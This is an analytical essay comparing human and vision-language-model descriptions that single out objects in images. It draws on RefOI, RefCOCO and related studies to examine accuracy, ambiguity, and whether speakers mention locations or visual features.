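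The choice between speech and writing hardly matters for comparing people with models, because GPT-4o's best result under any instruction was 65.59%, far below both human figures. The data are too limited to show that people refer more successfully when they speak.

They are also data about transcripts rather than speech. Ma and colleagues kept no audio, so the listeners must have read transcripts, which leave out cues such as a heavy stress on "left" in "the *left* one", or a pause before "left" after the speaker notices a second dolphin. The annotators could correct the transcripts but didn't have to, and some still contain an occasional "um" or a software error, such as "the blue shores of the man" for a man's blue shorts. Readers have to work out what the speaker meant in such cases, a problem hearers would not have had.

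### Playing for points or writing alone

The length and plainness of human descriptions depend a good deal on how researchers ask for them. This is clear in the older datasets because several use photographs from the same source.

Kazemzadeh and colleagues' ReferItGame produced 130,525 successful descriptions of 96,654 objects. Players were timed, and paid workers received their money after ten successful rounds, so the best strategy was to type the shortest phrase likely to work. *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020), a survey of datasets and methods, notes that the descriptions are also short because some photographs contain only one object of the target's class.

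The game also favoured conventional wording when people played against the computer, which they could do if no partner was online. Without access to the picture, the computer compared the player's phrase with five that others had written for the same object, and marked it wrong if no words overlapped. A clear description in unusual words would fail. This affected at most 8% of the successful rounds, but those rounds can't show how varied people's wording is.

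Researchers later ran the same game on COCO photographs to make RefCOCO, and ran it again with location words forbidden to make RefCOCO+. Mao and colleagues collected RefCOCOg without the game. One worker wrote a description alone, and a different worker later tried to click on the object described. If the click missed, another worker wrote a new description, for up to three rounds.

| Dataset | How people wrote the descriptions | Average length |
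|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | timed game with a partner | 3.61 words |
| RefCOCO+ | the same game, without location words | 3.53 words |
| RefCOCOg | alone, with a later check | 8.43 words |

Forbidding location words barely changed the length of descriptions. Players replaced "left" with an equally short attribute, so RefCOCO's brevity doesn't depend on location terms. Descriptions written without a clock or partner were more than twice as long. Where game players wrote "Goalie" and "Right dude", a RefCOCOg worker wrote "The goalie wearing an orange and black shirt".

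RefCOCO's images contain more objects of the same type on average than RefCOCOg's, so harder pictures can't explain why RefCOCOg's descriptions are longer. The instructions can probably explain some of the difference, because Mao and colleagues asked for rich and natural descriptions, while the rules of the game encouraged concise ones. We therefore can't say how much of the extra length comes from people working alone and how much from the instructions.

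Whether a model seems wordier than people therefore depends on the dataset. An eight-word description is long compared with those in RefCOCO but normal compared with those in RefCOCOg. A model trained on RefCOCO+ would have little chance to learn location terms, so it would be unfair to compare its choices with those of people who could use any words.

Some newer datasets offer no baseline for human wording. *Referring to Any Person* (Jiang, 2025) describes HumanRef, for which annotators listed the properties of people in a photograph and a large language model turned the lists into 103,028 referring expressions.

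Like RefCOCOg's annotators, RefOI's had no partner waiting for an answer, yet their written descriptions of dolphins and muffins are nearly as short as those in ReferItGame. RefOI has an advantage as a measure of human success because its figures include failed descriptions, for people as well as for models. RefCOCOg and the published analyses of ReferItGame include only descriptions that led a listener to the target, so they can't be used to measure how often people succeed.

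### Four people as the human baseline

RefOI's main weakness is its small number of speakers. Its four annotators produced an average of more than 1,800 descriptions each, and nine people judged the models' descriptions. Another 12 people took part in a separate experiment with pairs of simple shapes. With 1,485 targets, the dataset gives a precise picture of how the four annotators describe things, but it is much weaker evidence of how other people would.

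Individual habits differ enough, especially for location terms, that a small group of participants can be misleading. More than a third of Viethen and Dale's participants never used an unnecessary spatial relation. A random group of four from that experiment would include none of these people about 15% of the time, and would then overstate how often people in general mention location.

Repetition may also have affected the descriptions. Some of Viethen and Dale's participants changed their habits within ten scenes, and an annotator who has described several hundred objects has had far more time to settle on a formula. "The cake on the right" and "the cake in the top left corner" read like products of a routine that can be applied quickly to any picture, whereas someone describing a single cake to a friend might mention the cherries. Ma and colleagues also trained the annotators, but their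 published account shows the interface and not the training, so it is hard to know whether the annotators already preferred short phrases.

The annotators' English is also sometimes unusual. They wrote of shorts "weared by the left runner" and referred to dolphins as whales, sharks and, twice, penguins. Listeners could usually still tell which object was meant, since "the penguin on the left" is clear enough in an image of two dolphins. But speakers who are unsure what to call an object have an extra reason to describe it by its location.

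Despite these doubts, four careful people are enough to show that a few words can identify the targets, since that only requires someone to do it. But they are a much poorer guide to how often people in general would describe an object by its location rather than its colour. The larger experiments on human speakers are better evidence for that than RefOI.

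## Do the descriptions identify the intended object?

In RefOI, listeners found the target from about nine in ten human descriptions, but from only six in ten of those by GPT-4o, the most successful of the eight models. The table gives the outcomes of Ma and colleagues' listening test. The model results in the table and the rest of this comparison come from the default instruction.

| Speaker | Found the target | Clicked on the wrong place | Reported several matches | Found no match |
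|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, spoken | 92.20% | 6.93% | 0.74% | 0.13% |
| People, written | 89.29% | 7.68% | 2.36% | 0.67% |
| GPT-4o | 59.80% | 11.98% | 24.04% | 4.18% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 52.19% | 20.20% | 24.92% | 2.69% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 26.67% | 2.89% | 47.34% | 23.10% |
| GLaMM | 3.84% | 7.33% | 15.29% | 73.54% |

InternLM-XComposer2 did best among the open models, which anyone can download and run. The four models missing from the table, MiniCPM and the three sizes of LLaVA, scored between 39% and 47%. With 1,485 targets, the standard error of each model's accuracy is at most 1.3 points. The 32-point gap between GPT-4o and the spoken descriptions is therefore far too large to be due to chance in which images Ma and colleagues picked.

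GLaMM often returned placeholders instead of descriptions, which is probably why listeners found no match for nearly three quarters of its answers. Its real descriptions also seem poor. For example, it called the yellow cupcake "a small piece of a red candy". Even when listeners found at least one object that seemed to fit, they identified the target only about 15% of the time.

CogVLM-Grounding was the weakest model apart from GLaMM. Its short answers rarely led listeners to the wrong object, even less often than people's descriptions did, because listeners reported that a description like "a yellow taxi cab" fitted several taxis. It also sometimes named only part of the target. For example, it described the cupcake as "a yellow frosting flower", and a listener looking for a flower might well report that there wasn't one.

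### Ambiguous descriptions and false ones

People and models failed in different ways. Listeners clicked on the wrong place in 89% of the failures with spoken human descriptions, while in 60% of GPT-4o's failures they reported several matches. GPT-4o's failure rate was 32.4 percentage points higher than that of the spoken descriptions. Several matches account for 23.3 points of this gap, wrong clicks for 5.1, and descriptions that seemed to match nothing for 4.1.

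GPT-4o's description of the cupcake was detailed but could still be ambiguous. It mentioned yellow frosting shaped like a flower, green frosting leaves on the side and yellow sprinkles around the base. Two of the human writers called the same cake "the farther yellow cake" and "the second yellow cupcake from the front", so the tray must have held at least one other yellow cake. If that cake was decorated the same way, none of GPT-4o's details would rule it out, and the description would fail Dale and Reiter's test, which requires a description to distinguish the target no matter how many true properties it contains.

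Wrong clicks are harder to interpret because they have several possible causes. A listener who understood the description could still click just outside the outline of a thin object. Or the description might fit two objects and the listener might notice only one. Some of the models' descriptions were also plainly of the wrong object. Two of the LLaVA models, for example, described a purple bus when the box marked a taxi. One of them, LLaVA-13B, had the highest rate of wrong clicks (26.26%), about equal to its rate of several matches.

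A model can also give a false distinguishing detail, whereas the cupcake description was only ambiguous. One image shows biscuits with smiling faces on a cooling rack. People called the target "the third biscuit from the bottom up" and "the middle smiling face", but InternLM-XComposer2 called it the fourth from the left in its row. For the taxi, GPT-4o wrote that the car was facing left and InternLM-XComposer2 wrote that it was facing right, so at least one of them was wrong.

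An ambiguous description causes a listener less trouble than a false one. Someone who sees that a description fits three cakes can take a few seconds to ask which one is meant, but someone who follows a false description to the wrong cake has no reason to ask. GPT-4o misleads listeners less than its overall accuracy suggests, since its descriptions led to wrong clicks only about five percentage points more often than people's spoken descriptions did. The same isn't true of InternLM-XComposer2, because a fifth of its descriptions led to wrong clicks.

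### The effect of similar objects

RefOI's most informative comparison is between same-class images and images in which the target is the only object of its class. The last column of the table gives accuracy in same-class images divided by accuracy in the others. If a speaker recognises targets equally well in both, this ratio roughly estimates how often it distinguishes a target it has recognised.

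| Speaker | Only object of its class | Same-class images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, spoken | 93.50% | 91.74% | 0.98 |
| People, written | 91.26% | 88.31% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 83.33% | 48.14% | 0.58 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 81.70% | 37.56% | 0.46 |
| LLaVA-34B | 81.10% | 29.41% | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-13B | 81.91% | 28.80% | 0.35 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | 82.72% | 26.49% | 0.32 |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 53.46% | 13.39% | 0.25 |
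| LLaVA-7B | 81.50% | 18.63% | 0.23 |

When another object of the same class was present, the accuracy of GPT-4o's descriptions fell by 35 points, while that of spoken human descriptions fell by less than two points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o was about 10 points behind people in images without such an object and 44 points behind in images with one.

Six of the models scored between 81% and 83% when the target was the only object of its class, but between 19% and 48% when the image contained other objects of that class. GPT-4o and LLaVA-7B therefore differ in this test almost entirely in how well they distinguish similar objects.

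A model's overall accuracy therefore also depends on the mix of images. About two thirds of RefOI's images are same-class images, so they get about two thirds of the weight in GPT-4o's average of 59.80%. If half the images were same-class, GPT-4o would have scored about 66% with the same accuracy on each kind.

### Recognising an object and telling it apart

Ma and colleagues conclude that recognising objects is not the models' main difficulty. For an image of a fire truck in a parade, a person wrote "the fire truck farthest from the camera". The models' answers include "Ambulance", which misidentifies the target, and "Red fire truck", which names it correctly but doesn't distinguish it if the other fire trucks are red too.

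The design of RefOI supports their conclusion, because each of the 50 classes has images of both kinds. A model that couldn't recognise lemons should fail on a lone lemon as well as on one in a bowl of lemons. The main difference is in what the description has to include, since the word "lemon" is enough to identify the lone lemon but not one in the bowl. A model that captions the marked object and ignores the others will therefore usually succeed on the lone lemon and usually fail in the bowl, which is roughly the pattern LLaVA-7B shows.

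Unfamiliar kinds of object reduced accuracy much less than the presence of similar objects did. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.31% for the 25 COCO classes and 56.28% for the 25 others. InternLM-XComposer2 had a similar gap of eight points, and people had practically none. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward COCO's classes in most of the models. The evidence is reasonable for GPT-4o, InternLM-XComposer2 and MiniCPM, but the differences for the LLaVA models and CogVLM-Grounding are small enough to be due to chance, and LLaVA-13B did slightly better on the classes outside COCO. Even the largest of these gaps is less than a quarter of the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy when a similar object was present.

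However, same-class images may also be harder because an object that shares a photograph with several others of its kind is likely to be smaller. Small targets are harder for listeners to click on, but this can't explain much of the drop, because listeners nearly always clicked on the same targets correctly after reading people's descriptions. Small targets may also be harder for a model to see. A person can tell that one distant cupcake has a cherry and its neighbour doesn't, but a model may miss the cherry. Its description would then be ambiguous because it missed that detail, not because it ignored the distractors. Comparing targets of equal size would help to separate these explanations, but Ma and colleagues broke down their results by class, not size.

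The red box can also cause errors in crowded pictures, where it is more likely to enclose part of another object, as it may have with the taxi and the bus. The model may then describe that object instead. Simple pictures can also hide recognition errors. If a photograph shows one large dolphin and some water, a listener who reads "the penguin" will probably click on the dolphin anyway. GPT-4o's 83% on the easier images may therefore overstate how well it recognises objects, and some of the failures on same-class images may be recognition errors that a simpler picture would have hidden.

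Ambiguity that listeners noticed and reported accounts for 27 to 36 of the 44 percentage points between GPT-4o and people in same-class images, which leaves 8 to 17 points for these other causes. Ma and colleagues don't give the kinds of failure separately for the two sets of images, but their percentages are enough to calculate these limits. Listeners reported several matches for 357 of GPT-4o's descriptions. Only 82 of its descriptions failed in images where the target was the only object of its class, so at least 275 of the 357 came from same-class images. That is 28% of all same-class images, or 36% if all 357 came from them, compared with at most about 1% for spoken human descriptions.

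That leaves between 8 and 17 points for other causes, including misread boxes, false details and ambiguity that listeners missed. Most of GPT-4o's shortfall in same-class images therefore comes from descriptions that fitted more than one object. The listening test can't show whether the model overlooked the other objects, or saw them and couldn't find a difference.

### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people can find RefOI's targets from a leading 2026 model's descriptions, so the current size of the gap is unmeasured.

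Later studies of the same task leave this question open. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, people listened to descriptions of RefOI's images, but the untrained model was Molmo-7B, from 2024. It scored 62.83% in same-class images, compared with 84.83% for human descriptions. *GREx* tested GPT-4o mini, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs, but scored their descriptions by how much the wording overlapped with human answers, and a description can share most of its words with a human answer and still fit two objects.

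The nearest evidence about a newer model with human listeners comes from a different game. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets because individual baskets have no obvious names. One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them one at a time in a text chat. The other, the matcher, had the same 12 baskets plus four more and had to put the right ones in the same order. Each pair played four rounds, with the baskets in a new order each time.

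In the first round, people matched about 85% of the baskets correctly when GPT-5.2 was the director and about 80% when the director was a person. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 17 pairs with GPT-5.2 as director and 32 with a person, and it is much smaller than the 44-point gap in RefOI. The first round is the fairest comparison with RefOI because neither partner has earlier descriptions to draw on.

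After that, pairs of people improved to over 90% by the fourth round, while pairs with GPT-5.2 as director lost about 15 points per round. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall partly to GPT-5.2 describing baskets in the wrong order and partly to it using new words for baskets it had already described. Describing baskets in the wrong order is a failure to keep track of the task, and even a perfectly clear description of the wrong basket would count as an error.

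GPT-5.2's good start suggests that GPT-4o's 48% may be badly out of date. But the basket game is easier than RefOI in some respects. Each basket had its own picture, so the matcher didn't have to find a small target in a crowd or work with a box that might also enclose a neighbour. The matcher could also ask questions, which would clear up many of the descriptions that RefOI's listeners rejected as ambiguous. On the other hand, the director couldn't say "the one on the left", because the matcher's baskets were arranged differently.

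Results from pairs of models are less useful, because success with one partner may not carry over to another. In the first round, two copies of GPT-5.2 matched 92% of the baskets, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 matched 25% or 33%, depending on which model was the director. However, Zeng and colleagues ran each of these mixed pairings at most twice.

That limits what we can learn from the high scores in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in which both partners were always copies of the same model. When told to shorten their descriptions from round to round, pairs of GPT-5.5 matched 97.5% of the baskets in the fifth and last round, and pairs of GPT-5.2 matched 92.5%. In the less accurate sessions, a label such as "dark round basket" could stay the same from round to round and still fit more than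 one basket.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) uses a setup closer to RefOI's. Both players see the same board of 20 geometric pieces, but only the speaker sees which one is highlighted. Some pieces share an outline and differ only in colour or size, so naming the shape is not always enough. Unlike in RefOI, the pieces are abstract figures, and a wrong guess loses points and the round continues until the guesser finds the target. The final choice is therefore always correct, so only the first guess could be compared with RefOI's single click.

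Recent models still have more trouble understanding descriptions when the objects are similar. *ReferFlow* reported in October 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 3 to 5 points lower on all three measures of accuracy when the objects belonged to the same category than when they belonged to different ones. These figures measure understanding, so they can't be compared with GPT-4o's 35-point drop, but they make it unlikely that the newest models handle similar objects as easily as varied ones.

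## Do people name places where models name features?

A few words about location would have resolved many of the ambiguities that RefOI's listeners reported. Two cupcakes on a tray may both have yellow frosting, but only one is at the upper left. According to Ma and colleagues, people rely heavily on location terms, while the models tend to combine visual features. They call the models' habit "the underuse of minimal spatial cues". Some machine-written summaries of the paper reverse the finding, with the models favouring location.

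Even when stated in the right direction, the claim is easy to exaggerate. The models did use location terms, and people used plenty of attribute terms, often in the same phrase as a location. But the models rarely produced a location phrase that was both short and accurate.

### The cupcake, the biscuit and the taxi

For three same-class images, Ma and colleagues print all five human descriptions and one answer from each of the eight models. The tables below sort the terms in each description into attributes and three kinds of location. Distance from the camera counts as position in the image. The direction an object faces and details of one part of it, such as a flower on top of a cake, count as attributes because they don't tell the listener where the object is.

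The first image shows the tray of cupcakes.

| Speaker | Attribute terms | Position in the image | Relative to a landmark | Place in a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, written | yellow | farther | | |
| Person, written | yellow | upper left | | |
| Person, written | yellow | | | second from the front |
| Person, spoken | yellow | upper left | | |
| Person, spoken | yellow | top left corner | | |
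| GPT-4o | yellow flower-shaped frosting, green leaves, yellow sprinkles | | | |
| LLaVA-7B | yellow frosting, green flower | | | |
| LLaVA-13B | yellow frosting, green rose | top left corner of the red box | | |
| LLaVA-34B | yellow frosting, green ring, flower | middle, slightly left of centre | on a white tray | |
| MiniCPM | yellow frosting, green and white swirl, sprinkles | | | |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | yellow frosting, yellow flower | | | |
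| CogVLM-Grounding | yellow frosting | | | |
| GLaMM | small, red | | | |

All five human descriptions combine "yellow" with a location, using the color to narrow the choice and the location to pick out one cake. "Farther" normally compares two things, so there were probably only two yellow cakes, and even a rough location could separate them. Suppose the tray held 24 cakes, six in each quarter, and two were yellow. "The upper left cake" could then mean any of six cakes, and "the yellow cake" either of two. Using both terms would fail only if the two yellow cakes were in the same quarter. If the cakes were arranged at random, the chance of that would be 5 in 23, or about 22%.

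Only two models gave the cake's location. LLaVA-13B gave it relative to the red box, which the listener can't see. LLaVA-34B placed it near the middle of the image, but three of the human descriptions put it at the upper left, so a listener might well have looked at a different cake.

In the second image, biscuits with smiling faces lie on a cooling rack.

| Speaker | Attribute terms | Position in the image | Relative to a landmark | Place in a sequence |
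|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, written | | | | third |
| Person, written | | | | third from the bottom |
| Person, written | smiling | | | middle |
| Person, spoken (two descriptions) | | | | third from the bottom |
| GPT-4o | yellow, emoji-shaped, smiley face, black eyes | slightly offset to the left | on a rack, at the top of a stack | |
| LLaVA-7B | yellow, smiley face | | | |
| LLaVA-13B | yellow, details of the face | | on a rack | |
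| LLaVA-34B | yellow, details of the face | | on a rack | |
| MiniCPM | yellow, curved smile | | | |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | yellow, details of the face, uniform shape and size | | on a rack | fourth from the left |
| CogVLM-Grounding | yellow, black face | | | |
| GLaMM | no description | | | |

Here the people hardly mentioned appearance, presumably because the biscuits looked so alike. "The third cake" leaves out which end to count from, but it may still identify the target. If the third biscuit from the bottom is also the middle one, the line has five biscuits, and the target is third from either end.

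GPT-4o's description does include a location, but it is hard to reconcile with the human descriptions. A biscuit at the top of a stack is unlikely to be the middle one, and "slightly offset to the left" doesn't specify what the biscuit is offset from. InternLM-XComposer2 used the same kind of phrase as the people but a different number and direction. Both could be right if the rack held several rows, since a biscuit can be third from the bottom and fourth from the left. But the people counted in only one direction and expected to be understood, so it seems more likely that the model miscounted. Tumu and Kordjamshidi's finding in *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions* that recent models have difficulty with spatial reasoning supports this explanation.

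Two of the LLaVA models generated descriptions that included the rack and an explanation of how it cools biscuits. The rack is presented as a landmark, but it presumably holds all the biscuits, so mentioning it doesn't rule any of them out.

The third image is the busy street.

| Speaker | Attribute terms | Position in the image | Relative to a landmark | Place in a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
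| Person, written | yellow | | after the white car | |
| Person, written | yellow | | following the white car | |
| Person, written | | | nearest to the purple bus | |
| Person, spoken | yellow | | | second from the left |
| Person, spoken | yellow | | next to the purple bus | |
| GPT-4o | yellow, facing left, logo on the door | | between other vehicles | |
| LLaVA-7B (described the bus) | purple, double-decker, lettering | | on a street with other vehicles | |
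| LLaVA-13B (described the bus) | purple, double-decker, lettering | | behind a silver SUV | |
| LLaVA-34B | yellow, visible licence plate | right side | | |
| MiniCPM | yellow, licence plate number | | on the road | |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | yellow, number on its side, facing right | | in the middle of the street, amidst other vehicles | |
| CogVLM-Grounding | yellow | | | |
| GLaMM | no description | | | |

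Four of the five human descriptions use a landmark, and each landmark has a colour of its own. In "the taxi nearest to the purple bus", "purple" helps the listener find the bus, which makes the taxi easy to find. The description has no attribute term for the taxi.

The models' landmarks are less useful. "Between other vehicles" is true of nearly everything in heavy traffic. LLaVA-34B clearly placed the taxi on the right side of the image and mentioned that the scene contained several taxis, but its description identifies the taxi only if no other taxi is on the right. MiniCPM and InternLM-XComposer2 tried to single out the taxi by a number, which they read as "6H56A" and "BH56". These look like two readings of the same lettering, and a listener who saw the photograph at normal size might not read it any more accurately.

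### How often, and how late

All 15 human descriptions of the three objects contain a location term, and ten also contain an attribute term for the target. The models produced 22 descriptions, not counting two placeholders from GLaMM. Only eight of the 22 give a location other than the tray, the rack or the road, which the distractors shared, and one of those eight locates the bus instead of the taxi.

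All eight of these model descriptions put an attribute term first. GPT-4o spent 30 words describing the biscuit before starting to say where it was, and LLaVA-34B spent 37 on the cupcake. The longest of the 15 human descriptions is nine words. Someone listening to a model's description may therefore start comparing the frosting on several cakes before learning which part of the tray to look at.

We can't infer from these images how often people use location in general, because Ma and colleagues chose them to illustrate their argument, and three of the five biscuit descriptions are identical, which may reflect one annotator's habit. Two of the eight other human descriptions they print use only an attribute, "The purely black dog" and "The largest cookie". People evidently leave out location when one feature is enough. When the listener didn't need spatial relations, Viethen and Dale's participants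 likewise left them out of nearly two thirds of their descriptions.

### What a word cloud can hide

For the rest of RefOI, the published evidence on word choice consists of word clouds, which show more frequent words in larger type but give no counts. Ma and colleagues removed words with little meaning of their own, then made clouds for the written and spoken human descriptions and for each model under the default and brief instructions. They conclude that people rely heavily on location and that all the models favour visual features.

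A word cloud also makes location look rarer in long descriptions than it is. Suppose a person and a model each use "left" in 50 out of 100 descriptions. If the person's descriptions average three meaningful words and the model's average 25, "left" makes up 50 of the person's 300 words (17%) but only 50 of the model's 2,500 (2%). "Left" would look much smaller in the model's cloud, even though both used it equally often. Since most of the models in RefOI wrote much more than people did, some of the contrast between the clouds must come from length.

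A word cloud also cannot show what a word describes. In "the taxi on the left", "left" describes the taxi's location, but in "a taxi facing left" it describes the taxi's direction. Both uses make "left" larger in the cloud.

### Counting keywords

A fairer measure is the share of descriptions that mention location at all, regardless of length. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr used two keyword lists, one of about 70 location words and one of more than 150 attribute words, to classify each description as spatial, attribute-based, both or neither.

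They found that people relied mostly on location and that the untrained model, Molmo-7B, did not. The only machine speaker they compared that did was a version of Molmo they had trained with estimates of where a listener would look. The human descriptions in their tests came from RefCOCO as well as RefOI, so people's preference for location probably isn't just a habit of RefOI's four annotators.

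Two of Wright and Suhr's examples show how much the choice between place and feature depends on the object. For a bowl of sauce, the human description was "bowl on bottom left". Untrained Molmo gave the same location, but only after describing a white bowl, its red border and its brownish-red sauce. (The red border may well be the box that marked the target.) For a man in a group, the human description was "pink shirt", while Molmo described his shirt, his hair and the fact that he was looking left. People's clothes often differ enough to identify them, so a test set with many people should contain fewer location terms than one with many biscuits.

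The proportions also depend on how many images need a distinguishing phrase. In the sample of RefOI that Wright and Suhr tested with listeners, human descriptions averaged 1.4 words when the target was the only object of its class and 5.0 words when the image contained others of that class. A description of one or two words is often just a noun, so it falls in the "neither" group.

Keyword lists make mistakes of their own, because they match words without regard to what the words describe:

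- "Back" and "over" are on the location list, so "the man with his back to the camera" and "the woman with a coat over her arm" both count as spatial.
- "Left" and "right" count even when they describe a pose. Molmo's man "looking left" matches, as does "right hand raised to chin", which one of the trained models wrote about the same man.
- "Orange" is on the attribute list, and oranges are one of RefOI's 50 classes. "The orange on the left" therefore counts as using both kinds of term, although it names no attribute.
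- "The object inside the red box" matches "inside" and "red" before the model has described anything. Wright and Suhr noticed that untrained Molmo often began by repeating the instruction in this way. In the three images above, all 18 descriptions from the models that saw a red box mention it.
- "After", "following" and "farther" are missing from the location list, so "the yellow cab after that white car" counts as purely attribute-based.

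We can estimate the effect of such mistakes by applying the lists, as whole words, to the cupcake, biscuit and taxi descriptions.

| Descriptions that use location | By keyword | By reading them |
|---|---|---|
| People (15 descriptions) | 12 (80%) | 15 (100%) |
| Models (22 descriptions) | 13 (59%) | 8 (36%) |

The keyword lists miss three of the human location phrases. They also wrongly count five in the models' descriptions, mostly because of details such as frosting "on top" of a cake or lettering on the "side" of a bus. In these images, the mistakes make people and models look more alike than they are. If the same holds in the larger sample, the real difference between people and untrained Molmo is bigger than the keyword counts suggest. Three images are too few to establish that, and a sample with more people in it could contain different mistakes, but the obvious errors don't seem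 to have created the difference.

### When location is the better choice

Location is most useful when the objects are nearly identical. If ten biscuits have the same colour and face, attributes won't tell them apart, however many are listed. Two biscuits can't occupy the same place, so some location phrase always fits only one of them, although the phrase may be awkward.

A speaker who names a location can also avoid checking all the other cakes, as Elsner and colleagues suggested for their grids of shapes. The listener then has to search only part of the picture.

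These advantages shrink as a scene fills up. "Upper left" is little help if there are a dozen yellow cakes in the upper left, and counting to the seventeenth biscuit is tedious. Combining a feature with a location usually works better, as in "red baseball glove on the desk", an example from *Look Hear*, a study on predicting where people look as they listen to a description. "Red" and "on the desk" each exclude some of the other gloves.

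Describing an object by its position in the image also requires the speaker and listener to see the same image. RefOI's annotators knew that they would, but the models' instructions were less clear. Of the ten default versions of the instructions, only one refers to other objects "in the image", and none of the ten brief versions mentions an image. Most just ask for a description that lets another person find the object. A model could reasonably write for someone standing in the street, who can't use "the right side of the image" but can look for a logo on a taxi's door.

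The red box does imply an image, and several models' answers mentioned "the image", so this can't be the whole explanation. But the difference between the two tasks still makes people more likely than models to use location terms. Telling the models that the listener has the same photograph without the box would remove this difference. Wright and Suhr took their instructions from RefOI's brief versions, so their comparison has the same weakness.

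### When it fails

Location terms can fail when the speaker and listener aren't looking at the same photograph. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, studied speakers and listeners who share a scene but may see it from different viewpoints. For the mugs on an open shelf, a person on the far side counts from the other end, and "in front of the teapot" can become "behind the teapot". "The mug touching the teapot" and "the red mug" mean the same from both sides. The speaker can also write "on your left", but only after working out what the listener sees.

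Tang and colleagues collected 2,970 human descriptions in this setting and found that models were worse than pairs of people at both producing and interpreting descriptions. So attribute terms may be safer when viewpoints differ, but using more of them won't necessarily help a model, since it still has to choose ones that exclude the distractors.

Cropping an image causes a similar problem. Trimming the left half of the cupcake photograph may remove the cake at the upper left, leaving a different cake in that corner. A phrase such as "third from the bottom" still works after a crop at the top, but not after one that removes the bottom biscuit. A description that relates an object to a landmark works as long as the landmark stays in the picture.

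In a moving scene, even a good landmark may work for only a few seconds. "The yellow car following the white car" is an excellent description of a taxi in a photograph, but the white car may turn off at the next junction. The taxi will still be yellow, but so are many others in New York, and its licence plate will distinguish it from them. MiniCPM's description depended on the plate number, which made it a poor choice for a listener looking at a small photograph. If the model had read the number correctly, its description would have been the best of the 12 for someone trying to find that taxi an hour later.

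## When any of several words would do, which is chosen?

Photographs are a poor test of which words speakers prefer, because we rarely know which words would have identified the target. The smiling biscuits, for example, may have looked too alike for any attribute term to tell them apart. Ma and colleagues therefore drew simple pictures in which several words could each identify the target.

### Two shapes and four words

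Each picture shows two grey shapes, with a red arrow pointing to the target. The target is always the same small, light grey square, to the left of the other shape. A speaker can call it "the smaller one", "the lighter one", "the left one" or "the square one". The other shape changes in five steps for each property.

| Word for the target | What changes in the other shape | Target's value | Five steps |
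|---|---|---|---|
| smaller | size | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 |
| lighter | grey value (higher is lighter) | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 |
| square | rounding of the corners | 0 | 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12 |
| left | angle away from horizontal | none | −45°, −22.5°, 0°, 22.5°, 45° |

The combinations make 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 pictures.

The four words aren't all true of the target in every picture. At the first step for size, greyness or corners, the two shapes have the same value, so if they are the same size, neither is "the smaller one". All four words fit the target in 320 pictures, three fit in 240, two fit in 60, and only "left" fits in the other five.

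"Left" also differs from the other words in that it should fit best in the middle of its range, while they fit better towards one end. At 0° the two shapes are level, but at 45° in either direction the target is as far above or below the other shape as it is to the left of it.

Twelve people each saw a share of the pictures and picked one of four descriptions for each. Their instructions in *PixRefer*, the software released for the task, were to compare the target with the other shape and follow their first instinct. The options changed order from picture to picture, so habitually clicking the top one would not have favoured any word. Ma and colleagues collected three choices per picture, 1,875 in all, or about 156 per person.

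Ma and colleagues measured the probability that each of the three sizes of LLaVA assigned to each phrase, rather than having the models choose one. The phrases differ only in their second word, so this shows how likely each model was to continue "the" with "smaller", "lighter", "left" or "square".

### Bigger differences, more mentions

People chose a word more often when the difference it named was easier to see. The darker the other shape, for example, the more often they called the target "the lighter one". The LLaVA models' probabilities changed much less with the size of the difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models lack people's graded sensitivity to context.

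Some of the rise in people's curves occurs simply because a word that was false at the first step becomes true. Someone who picked at random among the true words would never choose "smaller" at the first step, where it is false, and would choose it about 29% of the time at every later step. The curve would jump once and then stay level, however large the difference became. But the plotted shares reach about 40% for "smaller" and "square" and 50% for "lighter". If those high points belong to people, as the written account suggests, people were also responding to the size of the difference.

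The same reasoning makes a flat curve look worse for a model. If LLaVA assigns "smaller" about the same probability when the shapes are the same size as when one is twice as large, it is ignoring which difference is most useful and also giving substantial probability to a false description.

Ma and colleagues used heatmaps to compare the words in pairs. In the heatmap for "small" against "left", the columns are the five angles and the rows are the five sizes. Each of the 25 cells covers the 25 pictures with that angle and size, with 75 human choices in total. The cell's shade shows the share of choices for "small" minus the share for "left", and darker shades mean a preference for "left". If people chose "small" 15 times and "left" 24 times in one cell, the value would be 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12, and the cell would be fairly dark. The other 36 choices, for "lighter" or "square", don't affect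 the shade. A value near zero can therefore mean that both words were popular or that hardly anyone used either.

The human heatmaps have clear boundaries between areas where one word is chosen more often and areas where the other is. The LLaVA heatmaps mostly don't, and often one word is chosen more often almost everywhere. Ma and colleagues did find some resemblance to people for LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-34B in the choice between "small" and "square". Single cells are weak evidence, because with 75 choices, a difference of 0.08 between two words each chosen about a quarter of the time is within one standard error of zero.

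### Was "left" the favourite?

Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about how strongly people prefer location. In the text, they report that spatial cues "slightly dominate" size, but in the caption to an example, they write that people "predominantly choose the spatial descriptor". In that example, two of the three people chose "left" and the other chose "smaller", while a model gave two thirds of its probability to "smaller" and "lighter". The example covers only three people and one picture, so it can't show what people usually choose.

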